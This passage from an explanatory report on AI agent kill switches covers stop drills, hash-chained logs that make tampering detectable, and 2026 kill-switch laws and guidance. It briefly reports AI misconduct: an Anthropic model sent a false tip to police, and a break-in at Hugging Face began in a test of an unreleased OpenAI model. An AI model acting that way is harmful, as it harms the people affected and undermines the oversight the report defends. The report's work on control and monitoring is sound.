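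The drill should include people too. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that operators must be able to continue essential work without the AI. In the payables company's drill, clerks would pay a day's urgent invoices by hand. A manager who has seen them do it will be less reluctant to order a stop.

### Records that show later changes

In 1995, the trader Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings with hidden losses of about £827 million. He ran its trading in Singapore and controlled the office that recorded his trades. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) draws the lesson that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. The same goes for the people who run a kill switch, because an operator who stopped the wrong agent, or stopped the right one too late, has a reason to change the recorded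 times.

The record of each stop should include who ordered it and when, its scope, when each enforcement point confirmed it, the last action each point allowed, and who restored the agent. The company can make later edits detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different one. If somebody changes "14:10" to "14:00" in one entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next.

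Somebody who controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries without breaking the chain. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor. If it does this every hour, the auditor's copy will expose any change to entries more than an hour old. A hash chain doesn't prevent changes or show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, which is another reason to compare the entries with the payment service's own records.

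The company also has to keep these records long enough to investigate incidents it discovers late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated the tip.

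### Rules for developers and rules for operators

Lawmakers proposed several kill-switch rules in 2026, but none specifies how many seconds a stop may take. Most concern developers of powerful models, so they would do little to ensure that the payables company can stop its own agent.

| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Whom it addresses | Nearest thing to a time limit, scope or test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
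| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with its duties postponed | Mainly the provider of a high-risk system | A halt in a safe state |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee | Large companies that offer costly models to others | Action "as soon as practicable", suspension of an account or user, and an audit after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Senate fast-track blocked, House version introduced | Developers | A shutdown control |
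| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Proposed | A standards agency, which would write guidance for organisations | Methods for finding and controlling agents |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | In a House committee | Mainly developers | Government power to suspend development |
| California's recommendations | Not binding | Large developers | Immediate shutdown orders, and proof in advance that a developer can shut a model down |
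| Five Eyes guidance | Published, voluntary | Organisations that use agents | A named person who can stop the agent |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system and bring it to a "safe state", as RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026) explains. The provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, must build in a way to do this. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both. The article doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit or test for the halt.

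High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the accounts-payable agent probably falls outside Article 14. Its duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

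The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover only companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, shut it down, end users' access, and suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use. Suspending an account comes closest to stopping one agent, but if the payables company's three agents are all on one account with the model's developer, suspending it would cut off all three.

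Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. This check is the best part of the bill because it doesn't rely on the company's word, but it comes after an emergency, and a required drill would find faults sooner.

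The bill's sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that it addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. So the government might have had no power under the bill to order a shutdown. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, but on 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

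Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. One objection is enough to block such a request, so the Senate hasn't voted on the bill itself. A House member introduced a bill with the same name eight days later.

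The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to the payables company's problem. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines for organisations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

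California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September, but it doesn't require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Existing state law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

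The agencies' report proposes that large developers demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, and that they report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would apply during court review, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. All of this needs legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Requiring a demonstration improves on the federal bill, but its value will depend on whether developers have to show that the stop works during faults or only under normal conditions.

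*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that applies most directly to the payables company, is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published it in May 2026. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, according to ASIS International's *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities*. A summary by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre adds that an organisation should decide before deployment who can stop the agent, and that an agent whose actions it can't contain isn't ready, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. This is sound advice, but a company could follow it by naming a manager who has never tested the stop.

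American agencies issued further voluntary practices on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The Mitiga co-founder complains that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, machine and network but leaves out identities and access tokens, which a company often has to revoke.

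Companies can set stricter terms by contract. Observer suggests that large buyers of AI agents should demand independent test results relevant to their own use, access to evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend a deployment. The payables company could require its vendor to stop payments within 17 seconds, measured at the payment service, even when the control store is unreachable. Insurers could add pressure, as they did when they made a second login step a condition of cyber insurance and companies adopted it to stay insured.
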